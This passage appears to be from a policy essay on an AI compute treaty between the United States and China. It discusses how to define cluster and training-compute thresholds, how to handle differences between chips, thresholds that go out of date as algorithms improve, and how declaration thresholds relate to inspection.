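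The job test is the fairest of the three because it counts the capacity working on a model, regardless of the size of the building. But peak capacity overstates what a chip with weaker software can do. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster running at 40% utilisation reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and one running at 30% takes 39 days, yet the treaty counts them as the same size.

Even the draft's limit on small clusters allows more computing capacity with some makers' chips than with others, because it now covers memory as well. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's computing speed and 128 GB of memory. An owner could have kept 20 of them unmonitored under the limit on computing capacity alone, but the memory limit allows only ten. Those ten have half the computing capacity of the 16 H100s that another owner may keep.

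Drafters can reduce these differences by stating the size threshold in capacity and giving inspectors a separate table that converts capacity into power, racks and links for each type of chip. Both sides would have to agree on the table and add to it whenever a new chip came out.

### Numbers that go out of date

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It wrote in the Federal Register that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computation than that. The department expected the rule to cover more companies as the technology advanced, but it also planned to update the threshold over time, which could slow the increase in the number of companies covered.

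Better algorithms make a fixed threshold fail in the opposite way, by allowing capable models to fall below it. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a given amount of computation become more capable over time. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by the historical factor of three a year, a developer in September 2026 could match a 10^26-operation model from September 2024 with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and would not have to report it. A regulator can respond by changing the number, but a treaty between rivals is harder to amend than a regulation. Outsiders may also fail to notice that a threshold has stopped working, because developers publish too little about many models for anyone to estimate their training computation confidently.

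Cluster limits have the same problem. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation needs about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about a month to reach 1.1 × 10^25. If the trend held for two years, an owner just below the threshold could then train an equally capable model in a ninth of the time without adding a chip.

Under the draft agreement, the threshold returns to its old value after thirty days if the United States and China disagree about a change. The treaty could instead lower the threshold every year by a fixed factor unless both sides agreed to keep it. With a factor of three, 10,000 chips would become about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two. Halls A, B and C would each exceed the threshold after the first year, even if they were not linked.

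Such a schedule would soon make some inspection methods unworkable. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They find that controlling declared facilities and tracking new chips remain feasible as thresholds fall, though at greater cost, while the search for hidden facilities fails first. But if the treaty body tracks every new chip, it needs to search for hidden chips only when the treaty begins.

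The treaty should therefore start with a threshold for declaring chips that is far below the threshold for restricting them. If owners of 1,000 or more chips have to register on the first day, inspectors will already know the sites affected by a later cut in the limit from 10,000 chips to 3,300. If registration starts at 10,000 instead, the treaty body will have to search for the smaller sites after their owners have had a year to prepare.
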